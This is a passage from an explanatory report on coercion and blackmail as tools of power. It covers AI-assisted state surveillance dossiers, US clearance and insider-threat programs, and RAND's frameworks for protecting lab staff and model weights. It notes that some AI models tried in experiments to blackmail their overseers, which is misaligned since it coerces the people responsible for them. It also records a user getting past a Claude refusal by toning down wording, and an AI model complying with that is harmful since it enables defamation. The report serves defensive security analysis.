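The third, a local state security bureau, produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. It also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and details of film screenings at the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they look like preparation for an operation on the ground. Anthropic's safeguards performed unevenly. The student got around a refusal, and in another case Claude complied over many sessions.

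The two Iranian units entered what they collected into a shared system called Arman. Each person's file held a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab for "action". One unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis listed 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

The units also vetted candidates for official positions. Vetting is where such files affect key individuals most directly, because whoever controls the files can keep out people who seem likely to refuse an order. A leader might also appoint someone because their file contains a secret. In Hübert and Little's model, a compromised subordinate may report more honestly.

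Opponents of a government can build similar files. Anthropic traced another operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its members collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, occupation, political views and arrest history. They also had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people from some 52,000 archived messages. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to tailor propaganda. But whoever holds the messages could also use them to threaten Iranians who spoke frankly to the fake activist.

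### European politicians and UN experts

The UAE operation was the only one of the six with files on members of a democratic parliament. One user ran it through a Claude persona called "Deadshot", which had standing instructions to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt. The user compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. There were also files on UN special rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the paramilitary force that has been fighting Sudan's army since 2023. The UAE denies this.

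The rest of the operation was propaganda. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, published reports under the name of a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the UAE. The instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended readers of the work.

Anthropic doesn't describe what the personal files contained, so they may have held nothing a blackmailer could use. Given the rest of the operation, the user more likely wanted them for lobbying or public attacks. A government that wants to discredit a UN expert gains by publishing what it has, while a blackmailer has to hold it back. The same file could still serve either purpose, and a politician who learned of it would not know which its owner intended. Hoover's files made members of Congress cautious in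 much the same way.

Some dossiers were invented. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and produced files with false allegations against an opposition politician. Claude searched for evidence of the allegations and found none. It identified one file as material for political defamation and refused some requests, but the user toned down the wording and carried on. Such a file may do little damage by itself, since fake text did little harm in Dan's experiment.

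### How much weight Anthropic's account can bear

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's own account of how Claude was misused. The company chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It can't see what the same users did with other companies' models, and it is more likely to catch careless operators who mention their employer than careful ones who don't. It also benefits from a reputation for vigilance and has hostile relations with China. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the same report accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly copying Claude's abilities.

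On the other hand, Anthropic admits failures that it could have left out, such as the refusal that a student got past by rephrasing. The UAE case was also awkward for Anthropic because MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought into it in two funding rounds, though its stake is probably small, according to The Intercept (2026). A company inventing or exaggerating cases is unlikely to have chosen that government.

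In a related case, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked the account to the surveillance vendor S2T. The platform closely matched a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Anthropic mentions no comparable outside evidence for the files on religious leaders or the search for informants in Syria.

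### Israel's archive of Palestinian phone calls

Leaks and interviews, which do not rely on an AI company's own reporting, suggest that another state has collected leverage on a much larger scale. In August 2025 three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one of the articles, cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

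Azure allowed Unit 8200 to store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands it regarded as suspects. Its staff spoke of storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held Israeli military data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it isn't clear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

If all of it were recorded speech, 100,000 people working full-time would need about a year to listen to it. Searching it with a model would cost $130 million at the rate Carlini and colleagues paid to search recorded calls, 65 cents per hour of audio. A rich state could afford that, and could spend far less by searching only the calls of people who interested it.

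The evidence for blackmail is much weaker than the evidence for the archive. +972 Magazine writes that the recordings can yield incriminating information on virtually any Palestinian, and names blackmail as one possible use. Human Rights Watch (2025) repeats a stronger claim, that the Israeli authorities had reportedly used the information to "blackmail people" in the West Bank. +972 Magazine describes no individual case of blackmail. The officer it quotes on the subject said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse, and that by now "almost no one" in the territories was clean. That is closer to selective prosecution, which Russian officials also preferred, than to blackmail over a private secret. Several of the sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

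The Israeli army replied that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law in countering terrorism. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it.

Microsoft's position changed as the evidence came out. In May 2025 it said that two reviews had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025). When the articles appeared, a spokesperson said the company had not known about any surveillance of civilians. Nine days later it announced a formal review by an outside law firm. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports that in late September the company disabled some of the cloud and AI services that an Israeli defence unit used, because the review had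 found preliminary support for the reports. Microsoft's findings make the army's flat denial hard to accept, but they concerned where the data was and don't settle whether anyone used it for blackmail.

In the same month as the articles on Unit 8200, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. The documents indicate that GoLaxy had profiled more than 100 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. GoLaxy denied collecting data specifically on US officials. Goldstein and Benson were concerned with propaganda tailored to its audience, so the profiles resemble the UAE's files on European politicians more than the files with a space for "handles". But persuading a politician requires knowing what they care about, and a coercer could use the same information to work out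 what they fear losing.

### Cheaper files on the same people

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support his view for the groups being targeted. China was watching Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong long before LLMs existed, and Iran was watching its opposition.

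Within a group, however, reducing the time each file takes can change who has a file compiled on them. In an invented example, ten analysts each work 1,600 hours a year and a file takes 20 hours. They can produce 800 files, enough to cover the bishops and the best-known activists. If AI cuts the time to one hour, they can produce 16,000, enough to add parish priests and college instructors. Or the service could dismiss nine of the ten analysts and still produce twice as many files. Anthropic makes a similar argument about hackers, writing that lower costs make "previously marginal targets viable", and the same logic seems to apply to surveillance.

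AI also lets governments without a large surveillance staff monitor many people. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to design and build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant removed the check for one from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. Fujimori's government needed a large staff to listen to far fewer people than Lakana 360 monitors.

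For someone who wants to coerce a few key individuals, files that are easier to compile may matter least at the top of the hierarchy. China would probably have kept a file on a cardinal anyway. The change is likely to be larger for the people around senior figures, such as a minister's secretary or a general's driver, and for junior officials who may be important in 20 years.

### After a ban

Anthropic banned the accounts behind all these operations, but that doesn't necessarily stop the work. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models, which they can run themselves, after Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so a downloadable model a few months behind the best could probably do most of this work.

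In Mali the ban ended Claude's help with design and programming, but the dossier software already ran on the government's own computers with a local model. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials told journalists that Unit 8200 had similarly expected Microsoft to cut it off and had backed up its data before that happened. A ban probably does the most harm to an operator in the middle of a conversation in a language they don't speak. It does much less harm to a service that has already finished its files, since the service can read them without AI.

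## US security clearances and insider-threat programs

A blackmailer with a file on an official has much less power if the official's employer already knows what is in it and has decided to keep the official on. To use invented numbers, suppose exposing an analyst's secret gambling losses would do her 100 units of harm (E), 60 from losing her job and 40 from her husband's reaction. In the earlier formula, she complies if (q − r)E is greater than C. With q = 0.8, r = 0.2 and C = 30, the left side is 60, so she complies. If she has told her employer and kept her job, E falls to 40 and the left side to 24, so she refuses. If she has told her husband too, the blackmailer has almost nothing left to threaten her with.

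The US government applies this principle when it decides who may see classified information. It has also shown what happens when an employer instead punishes people for having the secret.

### What the clearance rules count as leverage

The current rules for granting security clearances are the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. The director of national intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the role that oversees clearances. The 13 guidelines cover subjects from allegiance to the use of computers. Adjudicators apply them to the "whole person", weighing good and bad information together. One of the nine factors they must consider is "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress".

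| Subject | What can count against someone | What can count in their favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | It makes them vulnerable to coercion | Nobody can use it to coerce them any more |
| Personal conduct | They hide something that would damage their standing | They corrected the record before anyone confronted them, or took steps to remove the vulnerability |
| Money | Unpaid debts or concealed gambling losses | They are repaying creditors or getting financial counselling |
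| Foreign relatives | A foreign government could put pressure on them through the relative | A conflict of interest is unlikely, or they promptly reported contacts and threats |

Disclosure helps most when the leverage is a secret, as with the first two subjects. It does little for someone whose brother lives under a hostile government. The adjudicator can only judge how likely that government is to use the brother as leverage, and refuse the clearance if the risk seems too high.

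The guidelines treat concealment as more serious than many of the things people conceal. An applicant who refuses to answer an investigator's lawful questions truthfully will normally be denied a clearance. When damaging information emerges about someone who already has a clearance, the adjudicator considers whether that person volunteered it. But the adjudicator must also consider suspending them and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Employees who confess therefore can't be sure they will keep their jobs, and a blackmailer can exploit that uncertainty.

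SEAD 4 doesn't cover the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or other federal judges the president appoints. These are some of the people an executive coup would most depend on. Leaving most of them out makes sense, because a president who controlled the vetting of judges and legislators could use it to intimidate them, much as Hoover did with his files. But a judge with a damaging secret then has no comparable official process for disclosing it and having someone decide that it doesn't matter.

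### The purge of gay officials

In February 1950, shortly after Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that communists were working in the State Department, a senior official there revealed that the department had forced out 91 gay employees as security risks. The Senate asked a subcommittee under Clyde Hoey to investigate. Its report, *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950), concluded that gay people were unsuitable for any government job and were security risks, partly because foreign agents could blackmail them.

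The fear of blackmail had some basis. Police officers told the subcommittee about gangs that extorted money from gay men, sometimes by posing as police, and said that most victims were afraid to report it. Representatives of the FBI, the CIA and military intelligence agreed that spies could extort secrets in the same way, but this was mostly opinion. The report states that Nazi and communist agents had tried to blackmail American officials like this, but it doesn't describe the attempts or say that any succeeded.

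The report describes only one case in detail, and it was foreign and nearly 40 years old. Alfred Redl, an Austrian counterintelligence officer whose name the report misspells as "Raedl", supposedly gave Russia his country's war plans after Russian agents caught him with a man. The report says he killed himself shortly after the First World War began, but he died in May 1913, more than a year earlier. Some historians also doubt that the Russians blackmailed him, since they paid him large sums. A paper that the CIA (2024) declassified calls the story a "classic" example and also misspells his name as "Raedl", so the subcommittee and the agency probably relied on the same account.

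In *These People Are Frightened to Death*, a history based on the subcommittee's records, Adkins (2016) writes that evidence of gay employees' vulnerability to blackmail was lacking. The subcommittee heard from no gay witnesses. The acting head of a federal mediation agency told it that a gay employee was not necessarily a security risk and that each case should be decided individually. The subcommittee's chief counsel, who wrote the report, dismissed such views as unrealistic.

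The investigation immediately increased the number of cases civilian agencies handled, from about five a month (192 in the 39 months before April 1950) to about 55 a month (382 in the next seven months). In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower signed an order that effectively barred gay people from federal employment. Historians cited by Adkins estimate that between 5,000 and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and suicide was not uncommon.

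The purge gave blackmailers more leverage. It made dismissal the likely result of exposure, which in the example above raises E from 40 back to 100. Resigning quietly became harder because agencies now had to report the real reason for each departure. The FBI also told police departments across the country to note on fingerprint cards whether anyone they arrested worked for the federal government, so even an arrest far from Washington could end a federal career.

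It also produced lists that a foreign intelligence service could have used to find people to blackmail. The FBI gave government agencies a list of gay people that the Washington police had compiled, and the subcommittee at first planned a central index of names.

The government took decades to reverse the policy. The writer Linda Hirshman, quoted by UNC Libraries, says that within seven years a Navy report had rejected the subcommittee's findings. In 1975 the Civil Service Commission stopped agencies from dismissing people for being gay, but restrictions on clearances remained. According to AFSA's *Gays in the Foreign Service*, gay employees challenged these restrictions in court and established that the government had to show a connection between a person's sexuality and their ability to do the job.

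*Security Clearances* (1995), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), found that by March 1995 eight federal agencies no longer considered sexual orientation when granting clearances. President Bill Clinton extended this policy to the whole government that August. All eight agencies still worried about people concealing anything that might expose them to blackmail, but gay employees who were open about their orientation at work no longer had to fear losing a clearance because of it.

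### How often coercion has produced American spies

The best figures come from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre set up after the arrest of John Walker, who had sold Navy codes for about 20 years. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related offences. Most had been convicted, though some had fled, died or otherwise avoided trial. Researchers judged each person's main motive from published sources.

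| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Wish to please someone | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 (1%) | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
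| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Coercion was the main motive for five of the 209 people, or just over 2 per cent, and for none of the 141 who began in 1980 or later. It was at least a minor motive for 11 people, seven in the earliest group and two in each of the others.

This is much less than traditional accounts of spying suggest. Intelligence officers often summarise the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, the psychiatrist Charney (2014) traces the list to the memoirs of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected in 1979. It is a reasonable list of what a recruiter might try, but it doesn't show how often each motive works.

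Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, after which the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten Americans' relatives trapped behind it, and to growing acceptance of gay people, which made it less useful to threaten to expose them. Both explanations are plausible, but the timing doesn't fit very well. Coercion had already disappeared as a main motive among people who began spying in the 1980s, when the Wall stood for nearly the whole decade and agencies could still deny clearances to gay people. Recruiters may have found that money worked better.

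The figures also give little support to the subcommittee's fears about gay officials. Of the 61 spies in the earliest group whose sexual orientation is known, only four were gay. This is weak evidence by itself, because the purge kept many gay people out of government and others hid their sexuality. But even if coercion explained all four cases, that would be four known spies in more than 30 years, while thousands of people lost their jobs in the purge.

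### Coerced spies who were never found

Herbig acknowledges that some spies remain undiscovered and that the government has kept other cases secret. Coerced spies may be especially hard to find. They don't need to walk into an embassy to offer their services, as many volunteers do, and they may have no unexplained money to spend. But someone under duress has more reason to confess, and a spy on trial has an obvious reason to claim coercion, so it is significant that so few did so convincingly.

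If a coerced spy were only a fifth as likely to be found as any other spy, the five known cases would represent 25, compared with 204 cases with other motives. Coercion would then account for about 11 per cent of the total, still far less than money does.

The table can also hide coercion that begins after someone has started spying for another reason. In one case Herbig describes, a furniture importer secretly working for China befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, and paid for his gambling trips to Las Vegas. He then asked to see documents from Bergersen's office. An FBI camera in a rental car recorded Bergersen saying he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. The importer didn't need to threaten him, because both knew what exposure would mean. The researchers reasonably recorded money as Bergersen's main motive, but once he had shared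 the report, he would have found it hard to stop.

The figures also cover only espionage and closely related crimes, which is a more important limitation for studying coups. They would leave out a judge who changed a ruling or a commander who stayed in barracks because of a threat at home. A foreign government that wants a steady supply of secrets needs a source who cooperates for years, so it has good reason to prefer money or friendship. A plotter may need only one signature, so coercion could be useful in a coup even if it is rare in espionage.

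### What insider-threat programs monitor

In October 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning had given WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents, President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587. It required federal agencies that handle classified information on computers to set up insider-threat programs, and created a national task force to help them. Standards issued the following year required each agency to appoint a senior official to run its program and to monitor users' activity on its classified networks. Monitoring software can record keystrokes, take screenshots and log which files a user copies.

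A small central team receives the alerts. It typically includes security, counterintelligence and human resources staff and legal advisers, and it can compare network activity with personnel and security records. If someone downloads 3,000 documents at midnight, the team checks whether the person had a deadline, was recently denied a promotion or is about to leave. It refers suspected espionage to the FBI and may refer less serious cases to the person's manager or a counsellor.

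Continuous vetting, which has replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years, covers clearance holders' lives outside work. Computers regularly check their names against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When a check raises an alert, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency first confirm that it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide the case under SEAD 4.

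The Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared staff and contractors in continuous vetting in 2021. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) lists continuous vetting among the government's "well-established measures" against insiders. The technology behind it has progressed more slowly. A new computer system for background checks, which the government expected in 2019, was still unfinished in 2025, so the agency running the checks continued to rely on old systems inherited from OPM.

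Checking people more than once is well justified. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) notes that most known insiders turn against their organisation after joining it, when the initial background check is already out of date. But continuous vetting can detect only leverage that leaves a record. It may reveal an unpaid debt or an arrest, but not an affair, a fake video or a threat to a brother abroad.

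Network monitoring can catch someone copying files, whether they act out of greed or fear. It is little use if the coercer wants a favourable ruling or silence, because neither requires unusual computer activity.

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the US military now runs AI models on classified networks, but most rules on insider threats refer only to people. In experiments, some models have tried to blackmail the people in charge of them, though this doesn't show that deployed models would do the same. Still, an AI agent that can read personnel files has the material for blackmail, so it makes sense to limit and monitor its access as the government does with human staff.

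### Whether the programs catch people

There is little public evidence that these programs work. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Among people who began spying after 1989, Herbig lists 107 cases in which a method of detection is known, counting some people more than once because they were caught by more than one method. Surveillance accounts for 38, tips for 24, telephone taps for ten, confessions for nine and offers to sell secrets for eight. The other 18 include network monitoring, suspicious polygraph results and analysis of a suspect's finances.

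These figures provide little evidence about insider-threat programs, because they end in 2015 and agencies often hide how they caught someone. Surveillance usually requires a suspect, so something else must have drawn attention to many of those people first. The FBI found the importer who recruited Bergersen, a Pentagon official, because the importer's name was in another suspected spy's address book. It began looking into a second Pentagon official because it happened to arrest the importer at that official's house. Both officials had Top Secret clearances.

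Insider-threat programs can also fail after someone notices a problem. In 2022, supervisors in the Massachusetts Air National Guard twice warned airman Jack Teixeira about how he was using classified intelligence. He kept his access and continued to post secrets in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Better monitoring software would not have helped much, because his supervisors had already noticed the problem and failed to stop him.

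The rarity of spies makes automated detection difficult. The Cato Institute (2021) counted 1,485 identified spies on US soil from 1990 to 2019, or about 50 a year, including those who targeted private companies. Suppose that 400 of the roughly four million people with clearances are secretly working for someone else, which is one in 10,000. Suppose also that a program flags 90 per cent of them each year, and only 1 per cent of everyone else. (All these figures except the number of clearances are invented.)

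| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real cases flagged | 360 | 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 40,000 | about 4,000 |
| Alerts that are correct | 1 in 112 | 1 in 21 |

If each alert takes ten hours to review, the government needs about 250 full-time reviewers for the sensitive setting. More than 99 per cent of the people they investigate will be innocent, so reviewers may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. The stricter setting cuts the work by about nine-tenths but misses half of the real cases. An LLM could read the records behind each alert and rule out some innocent explanations, but it could also dismiss a real case.

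A much smaller share of a program's alerts are false alarms when it looks for problems it can help with than when it looks for spies. Many more people have serious debts than spy for another country, and a credit record is fairly good evidence of debt. If the agency responds by offering financial counselling, most alerts about debt are useful. They are false alarms only if the agency treats debt as a sign of spying, since hardly any of the people flagged are spies.

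### Privacy, fear and asking for help

Monitoring can discourage people from getting that help. An official who is drinking heavily may avoid a doctor if the visit could end up in a security file. SEAD 4 tries to prevent this by forbidding negative conclusions based solely on mental health counselling, and officials say they almost never revoke a clearance over mental health alone. But a stay in a psychiatric hospital can still raise a concern under the same guidelines, and a worried employee may not trust that counselling will be treated differently. During the purge, Adkins writes, many gay people didn't apply for federal jobs, and others turned down promotions that would have brought more scrutiny. People who avoid counselling for similar reasons may remain easier to blackmail.

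The programs may also create records of an employee's messages, debts and disputes with a manager, which would be at least as useful to a thief as the clearance forms stolen from OPM. A director who wanted to coerce staff or replace them with loyalists could abuse these records too, and would have better information than Hoover did. The rule that resolves doubt against the employee would make many dismissals easy to justify. Anyone with the power to revoke clearances also has leverage over people whose careers depend on them.

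Defenders of monitoring can reply that these dangers depend on how an agency runs its program. It can collect less data, delete records after clearing someone, and log every search its investigators make. It can also keep counselling separate from security investigations, so that employees can ask for advice before deciding whether to make a formal report.

The most valuable protection against blackmail may be a safe way to report it. Under SEAD 4, adjudicators already give credit to people who promptly report threats from foreigners, voluntarily correct an omission or take steps to remove a vulnerability. They can also excuse a crime committed under pressure, if the pressure has ended. An agency could reassure employees further by promising that nobody will lose their job merely because of an embarrassing secret they disclose while reporting a threat. It might still have to restrict their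 access for a while, but it could keep paying them and tell them how long the review will take.

Even a modest increase in reporting could make a large difference. If each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, as assumed earlier, a coercer who approaches ten people has about a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden. If a safer procedure raises the chance of reporting to 20 per cent, the coercer's chance of staying hidden falls to about 11 per cent. Good evidence on how much such procedures increase reporting is hard to get, because a successful report may prevent the crime that researchers would otherwise count.

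An agency could reasonably treat people who report being coerced more leniently the earlier they come forward and the less harm they have done. Someone who has passed on one harmless memo needs a reason to report it before the coercer asks for something worse. But an agency cannot promise to forgive everything, because someone who has already handed over secrets may have put lives at risk, and guaranteed immunity would tempt people to sell information and later claim they had been blackmailed.

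Employees also need a way to report coercion outside their chain of command, in case the coercer is their boss. Federal employees can go to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within an agency, or in some cases to the intelligence committees in Congress. But the president can dismiss many inspectors general, so the committees may matter most when the threat comes from the White House.

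## Protecting the staff of frontier AI labs

Most employees of frontier labs work for private companies on unclassified projects, so security clearance rules don't cover them. Their employers largely decide how to vet, monitor and protect them. Some of these employees could give a plotter a powerful AI model, change how the model behaves, or keep quiet about how somebody else is using it.

### What a coercer could want

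| What the coercer wants | Who could provide it | How long that person has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model weights | An engineer who can copy them, or someone who approves copies | Usually for one act |
| Algorithmic insights | Many current and former researchers | For one conversation |
| A hidden change to a model's training | Staff who train the model, and those who review or test it | Until the model is in use, and perhaps longer |
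| Approval to release a model | A senior executive or safety official | For one decision |
| Silence about misuse by the lab's leaders | Everyone who notices | Indefinitely |

An outsider would probably want the weights, because whoever has them can run the model without the lab's restrictions. A head of state or lab executive who plans a coup may already have access to the model and would care more about the last three rows.

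Coercers can replace some targets more easily than others. If many researchers know a valuable training method, someone who fails to coerce one can try another. Only one or two executives may be able to approve a release, which leaves fewer alternatives. Silence is the hardest to obtain, because any one person who knows can speak out.

### RAND's list of threats

The research organisation RAND published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier labs. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing emails to a military takeover, and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

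Extortion is one of the 38 attack methods RAND lists. It includes threats of physical, legal or financial harm to employees or their family and friends. Attackers often create leverage by persuading someone to break a seemingly minor rule and then threatening to report them. The official who passed on a memo in the earlier example was in a similar position. RAND's two real examples come from outside the AI industry. Russia reportedly threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless the officers spied for it, and China has reportedly threatened exiles around the world.

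The entry on bribery also covers people who help out of resentment or belief. A recruiter can lie about who they are and what they want, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to be slowing it down. Such deception is safer for the recruiter than a threat, because the employee may not realise there is anything to report.

In July 2026 RAND published a companion framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which explains why algorithmic insights are harder to protect than model weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to give away in a phone call. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language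 models needed to reach a given level of performance.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they provide only one model. An insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Insights are therefore attractive to a foreign government or a rival lab, but would be little use to a military officer planning a coup within a month.

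Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones. Seven of the 44 involve influencing people:

- bribery and voluntary cooperation
- extortion
- seduction
- getting a trained agent hired
- pressure on the organisation itself, for example through an investor
- exploiting what former employees know
- drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation

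The last two are new. The entry on extortion is a shorter version of the 2024 one. Neither mentions threats to reveal an affair or a debt, though both are broad enough to include them.

### How feasible the experts thought coercion was

The ratings in the 2026 report come mainly from 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants rated human intelligence threats (attacks through people) as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with limited training, several days and up to $1,000.

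It is hard to tell how far this finding applies to coercion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix covers compartments and has no scores. Their examples of attacks that even the weakest attackers can carry out involve former employees and staff who fall for a trick, but not extortion. They say these attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, whereas a threat has to frighten someone who may be careful and honest.

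The scores also need cautious interpretation. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale, so a high score probably means that most experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed. Only three of the 20 had expertise in attacks through people, and only one had expertise in AI research.

On the other hand, AI may have made weak attackers more dangerous since the workshop. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, $1,000 is enough for at least 250 attempts to identify the person behind an anonymous account. RAND defines its attacker classes by money, skill and number of people. An attacker with good AI agents may prepare as well as one in a stronger class, but would still have to make a believable threat.

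### What each level asks of staff

Each level includes the measures at the levels below it, and the measures for insights are in addition to those for weights. The table lists the main measures that concern staff.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | To protect weights (2024) | Added to protect insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security training | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
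| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Regular training and practice attacks | Sharing only with people who need to know; exit procedures; protection for people who report concerns |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks, and screening every six months for people with access to weights | Spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour; formal compartments |
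| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Some monitoring of people with direct access; occasional integrity tests | Disclosing relationships that create a risk of coercion; limits on foreign travel; monitoring of communications |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works with the weights alone; guards and other personal protection | Security clearances or an equivalent; no remote work; possibly living on site |

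Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier labs may already take the measures at the first two levels. The third would begin to slow daily work. The fourth and fifth would change how a lab operates, and some of their measures could take years to prepare and might need government help. RAND wrote in 2024 that no lab could yet reach the fifth level of security for model weights.

The fifth level is also the first at which RAND recommends personal protection, including guards and help from counterintelligence specialists, so that key people are "less likely to be threatened or extorted". That seems too late, since RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten them. Guards for every engineer would be expensive, but well before reaching level 5 a lab could offer a security officer to call at night, legal advice, and a hotel room for a family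 under threat.

### How many people a coercer needs

RAND's third level requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

A simple model shows how much such rules can help. A coercer approaches possible approvers one at a time. Each complies with probability c, reports the threat with probability d, or refuses and says nothing. A report ends the plot, while a silent refusal only means that the coercer has to try someone else. If the rule requires k approvals, and there are plenty of people to try, the coercer's chance of getting them all before anyone reports is

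(c / (c + d))ᵏ

With the invented values c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the fraction is 0.6. The last column assumes that the security chief must be one of the approvers.

| Approvals needed | People approached in a successful plot, on average | Chance of success, any approvers | Chance of success, security chief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 22% | 11% |

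For each extra approval required, the coercer has to approach two more people on average, and the chance of success falls by two-fifths. Requiring a particular executive's approval halves the remaining chance, because the coercer can't turn to someone else if that executive refuses.

But the executive is also an obvious target, and may be the other approvers' boss. If the other approvers sign whatever the security chief tells them to, only the security chief has to be coerced, and the chance of success is 30 per cent however many signatures the rule requires. If colleagues trust one another and sign without checking, coercing any one of them is enough, and the chance returns to 60 per cent. Approvers should therefore come from different parts of the organisation and check the request for themselves.

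At its fourth level, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. This gives other staff time to notice what two coerced colleagues are doing.

Requiring several signatures also makes an action easier to block. Suppose a coercer wants to stop a lab from warning the government about a dangerous model. If one official must approve the warning, the coercer has a 30 per cent chance of blocking it. If three officials must all approve it, the coercer needs only one, and the chance of finding one who complies before anyone reports the attempt rises to about 53 per cent. Labs would do better to require several people for risky acts, such as copying weights, but let any one person pause a release or raise the alarm.

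### Making theft slower, or impossible

Copying the weights normally takes a single act. To slow this down, RAND suggests that, at the third level, researchers who need flexible access to the weights could work on a server that limits how much data each of them can take out, for example to one gigabyte a month. Some frontier models were already a terabyte or larger in 2024, so at that limit one person would need at least 1,000 months to remove one of them.

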